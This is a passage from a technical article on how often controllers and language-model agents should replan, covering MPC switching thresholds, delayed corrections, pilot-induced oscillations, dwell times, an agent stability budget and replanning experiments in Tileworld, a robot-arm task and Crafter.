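4. If it doesn't cross, its new position is on A's side, while the position the controller predicts is on B's side. The two are less than δ apart, so the line runs between them and is again within δ of the vehicle.

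In both cases the vehicle is still within δ of the line, and the next error can do the same. A sequence of errors, each smaller than one step, can therefore keep the vehicle from ever reaching a target. For a vehicle that travels at one metre per second, errors of just under 10 centimetres are enough if it replans ten times a second, and errors of just under 1 centimetre if it replans a hundred times a second. A better cost function or a longer planning horizon doesn't remove the problem, because the argument depends only on the controller's lack of memory.

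An obstacle creates the same kind of line. On one side of the line the vehicle would pass above the obstacle, and on the other it would pass below. Errors of about one step can keep the vehicle in front of the obstacle or make it crash.

### 50,000 runs per setting

The argument requires every error to point in the worst direction, which ordinary sensor noise rarely does for long. Tuna and colleagues therefore also simulated random noise. Their simulated vehicle moves towards an obstacle at a constant speed of 1, and at each step it also moves up or down at a speed of 1. The obstacle covers heights from −0.5 to 0.5, and the vehicle has to be above or below it before reaching it. The vehicle starts 1.5 units away, at a random height between −1 and 1 that is usually close to zero. Each height reading contains an error drawn uniformly from −0.8 to 0.8.

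At height y, the controller's cost for passing below the obstacle is e^(2y) times its cost for passing above, so without a switching threshold it goes up whenever the height reading is positive and down whenever the reading is negative. The threshold is a *buffer gain*, μ. The controller changes sides only if the cost of its current side is more than μ times the cost of the other. A vehicle heading down then turns up only when its reading is above ½ ln μ, and one heading up turns down only when its reading is below −½ ln μ. These two heights are a distance s = ln μ apart.

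| Spacing s | Buffer gain μ | Crashes, δ = 0.1 | Crashes, δ = 0.01 | Crashes, δ = 0.001 | Average switches, δ = 0.1 | Average switches, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,110 | 5,927 | 6,125 | 2.61 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1,575 | 2,549 | 2,638 | 1.13 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 47 | 241 | 298 | 0.46 | 17.7 |
| 1.25 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 0.34 | 3.92 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

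Without a threshold, the vehicle crashed in 10% of runs with the longest step (δ = 0.1) and in 12% with the shortest (δ = 0.001). The average number of switches was a hundred times higher with the shortest step, but the vehicle also took 1,500 steps to reach the obstacle instead of 15. In both cases it changed direction at about 17% of steps.

Crashes rose by only a fifth because random errors partly cancel. A vehicle at a small height y above the axis gets more positive readings than negative ones, so on average it drifts upwards at a speed of y/0.8. Over the 1.5 units to the obstacle, this drift multiplies its starting height by about 6.5. With very fast replanning, only vehicles that start within about 0.08 of the axis fail to clear the obstacle in time. Longer steps help some of these vehicles escape, since a single step takes them further from the axis. Random noise is therefore much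 less harmful here than the worst case, in which errors of one step are enough to cause a crash.

A threshold reduced crashes at every replanning rate, but with s = 1.0 they still rose from 47 to 298 as the steps became shorter. At this spacing, an error of more than 0.5 can turn back a vehicle heading up from the axis until it has climbed 0.3. That climb takes three steps when δ is 0.1 and 300 when δ is 0.001, and each extra reading is another chance for a large error. With s = 1.5, no error can turn the vehicle back once it has climbed 0.05, and it didn't crash in any of 350,000 runs across seven values of δ.

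Tuna and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on δ. Noise won't cause a crash if no error exceeds s/2 and the vehicle starts more than (1 + s)/2 from the obstacle. With errors this small, a vehicle heading up turns down only if it is below the axis, and no later reading can then be high enough to turn it back up. For errors of up to 0.8, the guarantee requires a spacing of 1.6, or a μ of about 5, so the crash-free setting in the table is slightly too small to meet it.

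### Making the controller keep to its choice

The simplest remedy is a longer control horizon, which means the vehicle executes several steps before it measures again. It can then get far enough from the dividing line that the next error no longer matters. Tuna and colleagues point out that going without measurements can be harmful where conditions change quickly, and they propose two alternatives that still measure at every step.

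In *MPC with memory*, the controller stores the next M inputs of its current plan. After each measurement it solves two planning problems. One gives the cheapest plan of any kind, with cost V, and the other gives the cheapest plan that begins with the stored inputs, with cost W. The rule is:

- If W > μV, drop the old plan, execute the first input of the new one and store the next M.
- If W ≤ μV, execute the first stored input and add one new input to the end of the list.

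For example, with μ = 1.4, a controller keeps an old plan with a cost of 13 when the best new plan has a cost of 10. If the old plan's cost rises to 15, the controller drops it. The warm-start rule of Allan and colleagues allows any new plan with a lower cost, so a small error in a reading can still make the controller switch.

The simulated vehicle used the other alternative, *MPC with logic*, which stores only a label q for the controller's current option, such as "above" or "below". For the shared-drive agent, the label could be "Projects" or "Archive". The designer writes a separate cost function for each option, and the controller finds the best plan for each at every step. It changes q only when the current option's cost exceeds μ times the lowest cost among the options. Because the controller doesn't store any inputs, it can adjust its path freely within the current option. But the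 designer has to identify the options beforehand and find a suitable cost function for each, which is often difficult.

Tuna and colleagues also applied the logic method to a pendulum that can swing up to its balance point clockwise or counterclockwise. Standard MPC is sensitive to small errors near the boundary between the two directions. With a separate cost function for each direction, the margin for error depends on μ rather than on how often the controller measures, provided each plan covers the same length of time.

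They prove that both methods are stable without noise if the planning horizon is long enough. Their general argument that the methods tolerate more noise is less rigorous. It relies partly on what is "reasonable to expect", and they call their findings preliminary.

They also warn that too large a buffer gain can make a controller "obstinate rather than decisive". With the memory method, increasing μ or M doesn't always make the system more robust. With the logic method, a larger μ doesn't reduce robustness to measurement errors, but the system may take longer to reach its target, and a very large μ could prevent it from adapting to a major change. The crash counts don't measure this drawback, because the simulated obstacle never moves and both sides remain open, so a higher threshold is always better in that simulation.

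Lee (2026), in *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, notes that a planner that fixes which side a ship will pass other vessels on may fail if the manoeuvre becomes impossible or another vessel doesn't respond as expected. Lee's planner instead calculates a path for every combination of sides, or 2^M paths for M nearby ships, and follows the feasible path that scores best. In simulations with several moving vessels, it succeeded more often than planners that considered only one combination.

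Planners for robots that move among pedestrians also compare several routes, but give the current one an advantage. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) warns that frequent switching between routes can cause collisions even if the robot always picks the one with the lowest cost. It therefore multiplies the cost of the route chosen last time by a constant c between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to a buffer gain of 1/c. With c = 1 the robot always takes the lowest-cost route, and with c = 0 it keeps passing the obstacles on the same sides. *SHINE* (2024) uses a similar weight for robots in crowds, where rapid switching makes a robot's movements indecisive and hard for pedestrians to accommodate.

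For some systems, a threshold can provably ensure both safety and convergence. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) presents a controller with one mode for approaching the target and one for avoiding the obstacle, with a gap between the conditions for entering and leaving the avoidance mode. The paper proves that the vehicle never enters the obstacle and reaches its target from any obstacle-free starting point.

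### An obstacle that follows the vehicle

In another simulation by Tuna and colleagues, the readings are accurate, but the obstacle reacts to the vehicle. The vehicle starts at height 2 and has to reach a target at height 0, with the obstacle directly between them at height 1. At each step the vehicle can move one unit in any direction, including diagonally, while the obstacle can only move one unit sideways, between −1 and 1. The obstacle runs its own MPC, with a cost function that is zero whenever it is directly below the vehicle.

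The vehicle's controller plans six steps ahead and gives a high cost to positions near the obstacle's current location. It doesn't predict that the obstacle will follow. With standard MPC, the horizontal positions were:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The vehicle first heads right, and the obstacle follows one step behind. By step 2 the obstacle has moved to 1, so the route round its left side is now better, and the vehicle turns back. The obstacle follows it to the left, which makes the right side better again. The vehicle keeps moving from side to side at height 2 and never gets closer to the target.

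Tuna and colleagues then gave the vehicle a memory of five inputs and a buffer gain of 1.4, and left its cost function unchanged. When the obstacle moved to the right, the left route again had the lower cost, but the difference did not exceed the threshold. The vehicle continued round the right side and reached the target at step 6. The logic method gave similar results.

They compare the obstacle's movement to a measurement error of one full step, which is large for this vehicle. Unlike random noise, these errors don't cancel, because the obstacle always moves to the side the vehicle has chosen. An opponent that can make the current plan look slightly worse at the right moments can therefore block a controller without memory indefinitely, even if every reading is correct. The threshold worked here partly because the obstacle couldn't move beyond 1, so a vehicle that kept going right could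 get past it.

### Systems with no margin for error

At any fixed replanning rate, standard MPC with continuous cost functions and no hard constraints can still tolerate a small amount of noise. With hard constraints, it may tolerate none. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) presented cases in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* where arbitrarily small disturbances destroy stability. Teel explains in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that such disturbances can hold a system at a fixed distance from its target.

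A system with two state variables shows how this can happen. The input u lies between −1 and 1, |x| is the distance from the target at (0, 0), and

$$x_1^+ = x_1(1-u), \qquad x_2^+ = |x|\,u.$$

Each plan has two steps and must end exactly at the target. Whenever x₁ isn't zero, the only plan that does this is an input of 1 followed by an input of 0. From (1, 1), the first input takes the system to (0, 1.414). Since x₁ is now zero, the controller chooses an input of 0, which takes the system to the target.

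Suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to x₁ at every step. The first input takes the system to (0.001, 1.414). Because x₁ isn't quite zero, the new plan is again to apply 1 and then 0. The controller applies 1, and x₂ stays at about 1.414. Because the controller replans at every step, it never applies the second input, and the system never gets closer to the target. The tank planner that always postponed action failed in the same way. A smaller disturbance has the same effect. If the controller executes both inputs before replanning, the system reaches (0.002, 0) after two steps and then stays within 0.003 of the target.

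Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, trace such failures to limits on the state, or to terminal conditions combined with short planning horizons. These failures can't occur in linear systems with convex constraints, where the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. An obstacle makes the constraints non-convex because some of these lines pass through it. Zero robustness also requires both the control rule and the best plan's objective value to jump somewhere among the states from which the controller can find a plan. In the example, the input jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as x₁ moves away from zero.

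A jump doesn't always destroy robustness, however. In *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, Allan and Rawlings (2018) re-examined the system mentioned earlier in which x₁ changes by u and x₂ by u³. They call it "notorious" because only a control rule with jumps can stabilise it. When plans have three steps and must end at the target, the cost of the best plan jumps at the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. From (3, 3), which lies on this curve, the best plan is three inputs of −1. If x₂ is slightly smaller, no plan close to this one reaches the target, so the controller must start with a much larger input and the cost rises abruptly.

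Allan and Rawlings prove that the controller still tolerates small disturbances. After one step without a disturbance, the system is always in the region from which two more steps can reach the target, and this region doesn't touch the curve. For example, the first step from (3, 3) leads to (2, 2), while the curve's height at x₁ = 2 is only 0.89. A small disturbance can't push the system across that gap. The gap narrows near the target, but the jump in cost also shrinks there, so crossing the curve does little harm.

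This system comes from a 1995 paper by Meadows and colleagues, so the result doesn't overturn the examples of Grimm and colleagues. But it means engineers can't conclude that a controller is fragile just because its decisions jump. They also have to check whether a small disturbance can push the system across a jump while it is still far from its target. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) identifies a class of designs that stay stable despite small process disturbances and measurement errors. These designs have no hard limits on the state and use a suitable terminal cost instead of a terminal constraint. The paper's result also covers planners that follow the warm-start rule.

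## Late corrections and rapidly changing goals

False readings and a moving obstacle kept the simulated vehicle from settling on a side. Accurate, well-meant feedback can also keep an agent from settling if it arrives late. Suppose the owner of the shared drive reads an hourly summary and tells the agent to delete more boldly or more cautiously, but each summary describes the drive before the owner's last instruction took effect. The owner repeats an instruction that was already working, the agent goes too far, and the next instructions push it too far the other way.

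### Corrections based on old readings

The storage tank shows how much lateness a loop can take. Let d be the age of the reading in steps, and K the fraction of that reading that the controller corrects:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - K\,x(t-d).$$

With a current reading (d = 0), K = 1 removes the whole error in one step. With a reading that is one step old, the same K never settles. Suppose the level has been at 1 for a while when the controller starts:

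| Step | Actual level | Reading (one step old) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At step 1 the level is already on target, but the controller still has the old reading of 1 and pumps out another unit. Step 6 is identical to step 0, so the swing repeats forever. The swing would die out with K below 1 and grow with K above 1.

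For any delay, the loop is stable exactly when

$$0 < K < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

In *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this condition to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). At the upper limit, the level swings by a constant amount and repeats every 4d + 2 steps.

| Age of the reading (d) | Upper limit on K | Period of the swing at the limit |
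|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps |

The tank controller from the earlier sections has a K of 0.6, which is just low enough to keep the level stable when readings are two steps old. When readings are three steps old, K must be below 0.45, so this controller produces increasingly wide swings, with the level going from 1 to −1.64 and then to 2.44.

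Replanning more often doesn't help if the delay stays the same in seconds. With a one-second delay, a controller that acts once a second has a delay of d = 1 step, and a gain of K = 0.6 is safe. If it acts ten times a second, d is 10 and the same K is four times the safe limit, because the controller repeatedly corrects the same error. Frequent replanning is safe only if each correction shrinks roughly in proportion to the time between corrections.

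Matsunaga also covers systems with two state variables in which the correction points slightly the wrong way. A 30-degree error lowers the limit on K by 13% without a delay, from 2 to 1.73, but by a third when readings are five steps old, from 0.28 to 0.19. Late corrections therefore have to be more accurate as well as smaller.

The same equation describes a problem in training a neural network on many machines at once. Each machine calculates an adjustment to the network, but other machines have already changed the network by the time that adjustment arrives. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues derived the same limit in *At Stability's Edge* (2019), with K equal to the training step size multiplied by the curvature of the error being minimised. They tested it on an image-recognition network that had settled after 10,000 passes through its training data. They then added delays and looked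 for the largest step size at which the network stayed settled. As predicted, this step size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. In their calculations, the limit was lower still with *momentum*, a common technique that carries part of each adjustment over into the next. They recommend turning momentum off or modifying it when delays are long.

### Pilots and fly-by-wire aircraft

A pilot correcting an aircraft's motion is part of a feedback loop too. If the corrections are late or too strong, pilot and aircraft can fall into a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which each correction adds to the next swing. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes a test in which a helicopter pilot had to stay level with a board on a moving vehicle. The test showed no tendency towards these oscillations with the helicopter's normal delay of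 90 milliseconds, but a clear tendency when engineers added 100 milliseconds. The handling rating also worsened from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. However, delay may not have been the main cause, because the helicopter's movements can also shake the pilot's hand on the stick.

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer has to keep adjusting its control surfaces to hold it steady. The pilot's commands go through the computer to the same surfaces. On 8 August 1993 a Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. The pilot had 4,364 hours of military flying and had flown about 50 displays in the Gripen, according to Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the report of Sweden's accident investigation board. It describes the last seconds:

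1. Coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings, and pushed it forward.
2. After the aircraft had rolled about 20 degrees, he moved the stick the other way. The aircraft still rolled about 20 degrees past level.
3. While he was correcting this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick forward.
4. The aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. After two swings it was banked 35 degrees to the right with its nose 7 degrees below the horizon.
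5. Just before it reached that position, he had pulled the stick back. The nose rose very high, the aircraft lost speed, and he ejected.

He was unhurt. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

In steps 2 to 5 the pilot opposed the motion he felt, as a skilled pilot should, but the control surfaces can turn only so fast. They follow small stick movements almost at once because these stay within the limit. When large commands reverse quickly, a surface may still be moving towards the old position when the new command arrives. The National Research Council cites an analysis in which the effective delay between stick and pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. If each step in the tank example lasted 100 milliseconds, such a change would reduce the limit on K from 1 to 0.18.

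The computer had the same problem, because its stabilising commands also needed the surfaces to move quickly and the pilot's commands were already using all the available speed. The aircraft then strayed further than he expected, so he made larger corrections, which left even less speed for the computer. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two Saab engineers, explain that a saturated rate limiter sharply reduces the loop's stability margins, and they describe a way to compensate for the lag. Statens haverikommission attributed both this crash and a 1989 Gripen crash involving the same pilot to deficiencies in the control system.

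The strength of the corrections can also change without the pilot knowing. In April 1992 a YF-22, a prototype American fighter, was flying low over a runway in California. When the pilot raised the landing gear, the control software switched to settings that turned the same stick movement into a much larger pitch command. Engineers had not designed these settings for low, slow flight with the engine nozzles steering the aircraft, and the test team had not followed a rule to turn that steering off. The aircraft began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet and hit the runway after four or five swings. The pilot survived and at first thought that something had broken. Pilots doing precise work typically leave so little margin that strengthening their corrections by about 50% is enough to start a lasting oscillation.

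Pilots also make stronger corrections when a task demands more precision. During tests of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter, the aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from a tanker's refuelling basket. As its probe made contact, the aircraft began to oscillate violently and rose above the tanker's tail. Measurements from a later test showed that the pilot's stick movements tripled just before contact, as he stopped following the tanker and aimed at the basket. The testers had approached the danger gradually, but good handling at one distance was a poor predictor of handling at the next. Similarly, the first five test pilots of Boeing's 777 had no difficulty landing it, but an oscillation occurred on the thirty-fifth landing.

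The usual remedy for a learner caught in an oscillation is to let go of the stick and let the aircraft steady itself. This only works if the aircraft is stable and there is room to recover. Near the ground, a pilot may have to keep correcting even though the corrections are sustaining the oscillation. On a C-17 transport in 1993, the co-pilot gave commands opposite to the pilot's for two cycles at about 15 feet before the aircraft steadied. Engineers then reduced the aircraft's response to stick movements and removed unnecessary filtering that had added lag.

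### Switching between rules that each work

Instability can also arise without any delay, if an agent changes its rule or goal too often. Take two errors, x₁ and x₂, and two update rules:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rule A₁ replaces x₁ with twice x₂ and sets x₂ to zero. Rule A₂ does the reverse. From (0, 1), rule A₁ gives (2, 0) and then (0, 0). Either rule brings any starting point to zero within two steps. But if the agent alternates between them, starting with A₁, the errors are

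$$(0,1)\to(2,0)\to(0,4)\to(8,0)\to(0,16),$$

which is a fourfold increase every two steps. Each rule doubles an error while moving it to the other variable, and would clear it at the next step. The switch comes just before that step.

Engineers prevent this with a *dwell time*, a minimum time the system must keep one rule before switching to another. Two steps are enough here. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that each switch can add something like energy to the system, which then takes time to dissipate. If every rule is a stable linear system, a long enough dwell time always makes switching safe.

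An occasional early change does no lasting harm. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, limited the number of switches in any period of length T to

$$N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau_a},$$

where τₐ is the *average dwell time* and N₀ allows for short bursts. They proved that a family of stable linear rules remains stable for any N₀ if τₐ is long enough. A larger N₀ does, however, allow the error to grow more before it shrinks.

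### Eslami and Yu's stability budget

Eslami and Yu combine delay, switching and changing goals in one condition. They define *agency* as an AI system's authority to change parts of its own controller while it is running. A thermostat works without supervision but has no agency in this sense, because its rule is fixed. They distinguish five levels, shown here with examples from the shared drive:

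| Level | What the agent may change while running | Shared-drive example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | It deletes exact duplicates by a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | It adjusts how similar two files must be |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | It switches from comparing names to comparing contents |
| 4 | How its tools and steps fit together | It adds a backup step before each deletion |
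| 5 | Its goals and overall design | It decides to reorganise the whole drive |

Eslami and Yu treat *goal re-planning* as level 5. The agent works out a new goal from information that may already be old, so the goal becomes another variable in the loop, with its own delay. The designer has to restrict the goal to a permitted set and limit how fast it can change.

Their analysis uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the tank's stability proof. With everything else held fixed, it falls at a rate of at least γ. The agent's changes slow this fall or reverse it for a moment, and their main theorem guarantees stability if

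$$\rho L_\theta + \eta L_d + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_{a,c}} + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_{a,\sigma}} < \gamma.$$

- ρL_θ is the cost of adaptation, with ρ the fastest rate at which the agent adjusts its parameters.
- ηL_d is the cost of changing goals and other design variables, with η their fastest rate of change.
- βτ̄ is the cost of delay. The total delay τ̄ includes reasoning, tool calls, strategy choices and goal updates.
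- The last two terms are the costs of rearranging the workflow and of switching strategies. Each switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν, so a longer average dwell time τₐ makes the term smaller.

Eslami and Yu call this a *stability budget*, because an agent that uses more of γ for one kind of change has less for the others. Their simulated system has γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2 and β = 2.5. Without delay or adaptation, the formula requires an average dwell time of 1.3 seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds raises this to about 7.2 seconds, and with a delay above roughly 0.24 seconds, no dwell time is long enough for the guarantee.

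The simulations switched between two controllers, each stable on its own, according to the sign of one state variable. In one run, adaptation was slow, the average dwell time was 4 seconds and the delay was 0.03 seconds. This run stayed within the budget by 0.217, and the system settled. In another, adaptation was over twenty times faster, the dwell time was 0.4 seconds and the delay was 0.2 seconds. This run exceeded the budget by 4.662, and the system diverged. Across many combinations of dwell time and delay, the shortest safe dwell time increased with the delay. Without delay, it was close to the predicted 1.3 seconds (about 1.2 in the text and 1.35 in a caption).

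These runs illustrate the budget but are a weak test of it. The two main cases differ in three ways at once, and both are far from the predicted boundary. In the equations as printed, the adapting parameter has no effect on the system's state, so it can't have contributed to the divergence. The value of γ is calculated from the two controllers without the system's delayed term. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slower controller's error shrinks at a rate of only about 0.10, so the calculated surplus isn't guaranteed to hold for the simulated system. The simulations also never change a goal, so they don't test level 5.

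The theorem covers only a narrow kind of goal change. It shows that the goal variables settle along with everything else, so it applies to an agent whose revisions die out and not to one whose owner keeps sending new instructions. The model treats human signals as outside inputs, so it has no equation for a person who reacts to the machine, as the Gripen's pilot did. Eslami and Yu also set ambiguity to zero, which assumes that the agent understands every instruction exactly. They leave two topics to future work: how misunderstanding affects switching and goal changes, and systems of several agents, in which no single agent may be able to check the whole budget. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds its budget may still be stable.

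### What the remedies cost when a correction is urgent

The simplest remedy for delay is to make smaller corrections, but then errors take longer to remove. If the tank's readings are five steps old, the largest K that avoids overshooting is about 0.067, and the controller needs 20 steps to remove 90% of an error. That is too slow for an owner who sees the agent deleting the wrong folder.

Another option is to make one full correction and wait until its effect shows up in the readings. This may be almost as fast as making constant small corrections. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves for a simple class of training problems that updating at every step with delayed information is no better than taking one step and waiting for the result. The owner would give an instruction once and repeat it only if a summary written after the change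 still shows the problem. However, nobody corrects new errors during the wait.

A controller can also estimate the current level by keeping a record of corrections that don't yet show in its readings and adding their expected effects to the old reading. In the run with K = 1 and a reading one step old, it would subtract the unit it had just pumped out, calculate at step 1 that the level was now 0, and do nothing. This requires a good model. If the pump moved twice as much as expected, the level would swing between 1 and −1 forever. This kind of prediction also covers only the effects of the controller's own actions. The shared-drive agent can't use it to find out that an auditor has just asked for a folder to be kept, so that correction still arrives late.

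Minimum stays cause the most trouble when the current rule is dangerous. If the agent must keep each goal for an hour and adopted its current one at 10:55, an instruction at 11:00 to spare the auditor's folder would not take effect until 11:55. Hespanha and Morse point out that in some nonlinear systems the error can grow without limit before the minimum stay ends. They instead use a switching threshold, which keeps switching slow on average even with noise but lets the system replace a clearly failing controller at once. A designer could apply a minimum stay to goals the agent chooses for itself but exempt the owner's restrictions.

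An order to stop ends the loop, whereas an adjustment adds another correction to it. An agent that deletes files can stop immediately at any K and any dwell time, because the drive stays as it is while the agent does nothing. A controller flying an unstable aircraft can't safely pause in this way, because the aircraft needs continual correction to stay under control.

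## Language-model agents that replan at different intervals

An engineer can calculate how often the tank's controller should replan, but nobody has the equations to do this for a language-model agent, so researchers run the agent with different intervals between plans and count how often it succeeds. Long before language models existed, researchers tested simple programs this way in an artificial world called Tileworld.

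### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Tileworld is a grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes and steers around obstacles. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent works, at rates the researcher sets. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) hypothesized that the best way to decide when to think and when to act depends largely on the environment.

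In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finished their current plan before making another, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered after every step. The world kept changing while the agents planned. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they soon dropped plans for holes that had disappeared and noticed new holes nearby.

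In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned extra points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. A committed agent in this experiment ignored any new option that conflicted with its current plan, unless it was important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination.

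The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world there was usually time to deal with every option, so extra thinking did little harm. In the fastest world both agents failed at almost everything. As the rate of change rose between these extremes, the advantage of commitment grew and then shrank. Faster change gives an agent more options to weigh and less time to do it, which favours commitment, but it also makes each missed opportunity a greater loss.

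Pollack found no rate of change at which the least committed agent did best, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best in fast-changing worlds. The override may explain part of this difference because, like a switching threshold, it lets a committed agent react to a major change without stopping to consider every minor one.

### A robot arm with three replanning intervals

The main risk for a Tileworld agent was that its plan would become outdated. A language model's plan may also be wrong from the start, so replanning can help correct it even if nothing in the world changes.

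Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) examined this second use in *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications*. They had vision-language models, which take images as well as text, plan for a robot arm that moves objects into a basket or onto a plate. The instructions include rules about order, such as putting the lemon in before the orange but not immediately before it. In the hardest task, the robot sorts ingredients for a fruit salad to suit somebody who dislikes sour fruit. The model writes a list of "pick" and "place" actions with coordinates, and separate software works out how to move the arm.

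Each version of the planner ran 50 trials in each of 12 settings, which combined four tasks with three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick-17B). One version followed a fixed plan. The others replanned whenever an action failed, and two of them also replanned at regular intervals. All versions began with the same plan. The table shows how often each version completed the task with every object in place and every rule obeyed, averaged over the 12 settings.

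| When the planner makes a new plan | Old plan shown | Old plan not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | – |
| Only after a failed action | 40% | – |
| After every half of the task's length | 50% | 26% |
| After every two actions | 55% | 32% |

Replanning after a failure helped mainly with placing objects. In all 12 settings, it raised the share of trials in which every object reached its place, regardless of the order rules. The average increase was 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the increases were statistically significant. Nothing on the table moved unless the robot moved it, so the planner was correcting its own mistakes, such as coordinates that would make two objects collide. Replanning also allowed a second attempt, which the fixed plan did not.

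Replanning after a failure did not help with the order rules, because a robot that puts the orange in too early gets no error message. With GPT-4.1-mini in the fruit-sorting task, it raised the share of trials with every object in place from 69% to 96%, but the share that also obeyed the rules only rose from 8% to 9%. The shared-drive agent likewise gets no error message when it deletes a file that a colleague has just edited.

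Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 settings, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the interval makes no substantial difference as long as the planner is shown its old plan. That seems too cautious, because with about 50 trials per version, even a difference of 10 percentage points will often fail to reach significance. If the interval didn't matter, the shortest of the three should come first in about four settings, though the 12 settings share models and tasks and so are not independent tests. Planners with shorter intervals were also allowed more plans. In a task with 14 actions, the limits were 14 plans for the shortest interval, four for the middle one and two for the longest.

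In one setting, however, frequent replanning sharply reduced success. When Llama-4-Maverick packed coloured boxes, its first plan succeeded in 71% of trials. Replanning after failures raised this to 80%, but replanning every two actions lowered it to 31%, apparently because the model replaced many good plans with bad ones.

Showing the planner its old plan, with a note of which actions had succeeded, improved completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2 percentage points in those 21. Without the old plan, the planner starts over each time and can make new mistakes. If each new plan has a 10% chance of introducing an error, an agent that plans seven times avoids errors in 48% of runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the old plan or the note helped more, because the planner received both or neither.

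A planner that is shown its old plan can also repeat that plan's mistakes. In the fruit-sorting task, GPT-4.1-mini's first plan obeyed the order rules in only 10% of trials. With replanning every two actions, it completed the task in 18% of trials when shown the old plan and 33% when not. This difference was not statistically significant, but it fits a broader pattern in which planners that saw their old plan introduced fewer new rule violations and, in most comparisons, corrected fewer existing ones. The warm-start rule requires a cost function to compare the old and new plans, and these models had none.

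### A survival game with a best planning frequency in the middle

The robot arm did best, on average, with the shortest interval. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a best frequency between the extremes, and they offer a simple account of why one should exist. Let p_old be the agent's current plan, p_new a plan it could write now, and V(c, p) the reward it can expect if it follows plan p from situation c. The *planning advantage* is the average improvement from a new plan:

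$$A_{\text{plan}}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c,p_{\text{new}}) - V(c,p_{\text{old}})\right].$$

The agent should plan only if this exceeds the cost of planning, which has three parts. Two are the computation that the plan requires and the time it takes. The third is an *instability cost*,

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f\,(1-Q),$$

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and k is a constant. For example, an agent with Q = 0.5 has an instability cost of 0.5k if it plans at every step and 0.125k if it plans at every fourth. With Q = 0.9, the costs are 0.1k and 0.025k, so a better planner loses much less by planning often. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, because Paglieri and colleagues do not measure k or Q.

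The advantage of replanning tends to grow as the current plan ages. A detailed plan goes out of date sooner than a general one, and a surprising observation can immediately make either useless. An agent that replans at a fixed interval can therefore wait too long after a surprise or replan too often when everything is going as expected.

The main experiment used Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools, fights creatures and needs food and rest. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, played 100 games under each planning schedule.

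| Planning schedule | Score | Average output in tokens (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

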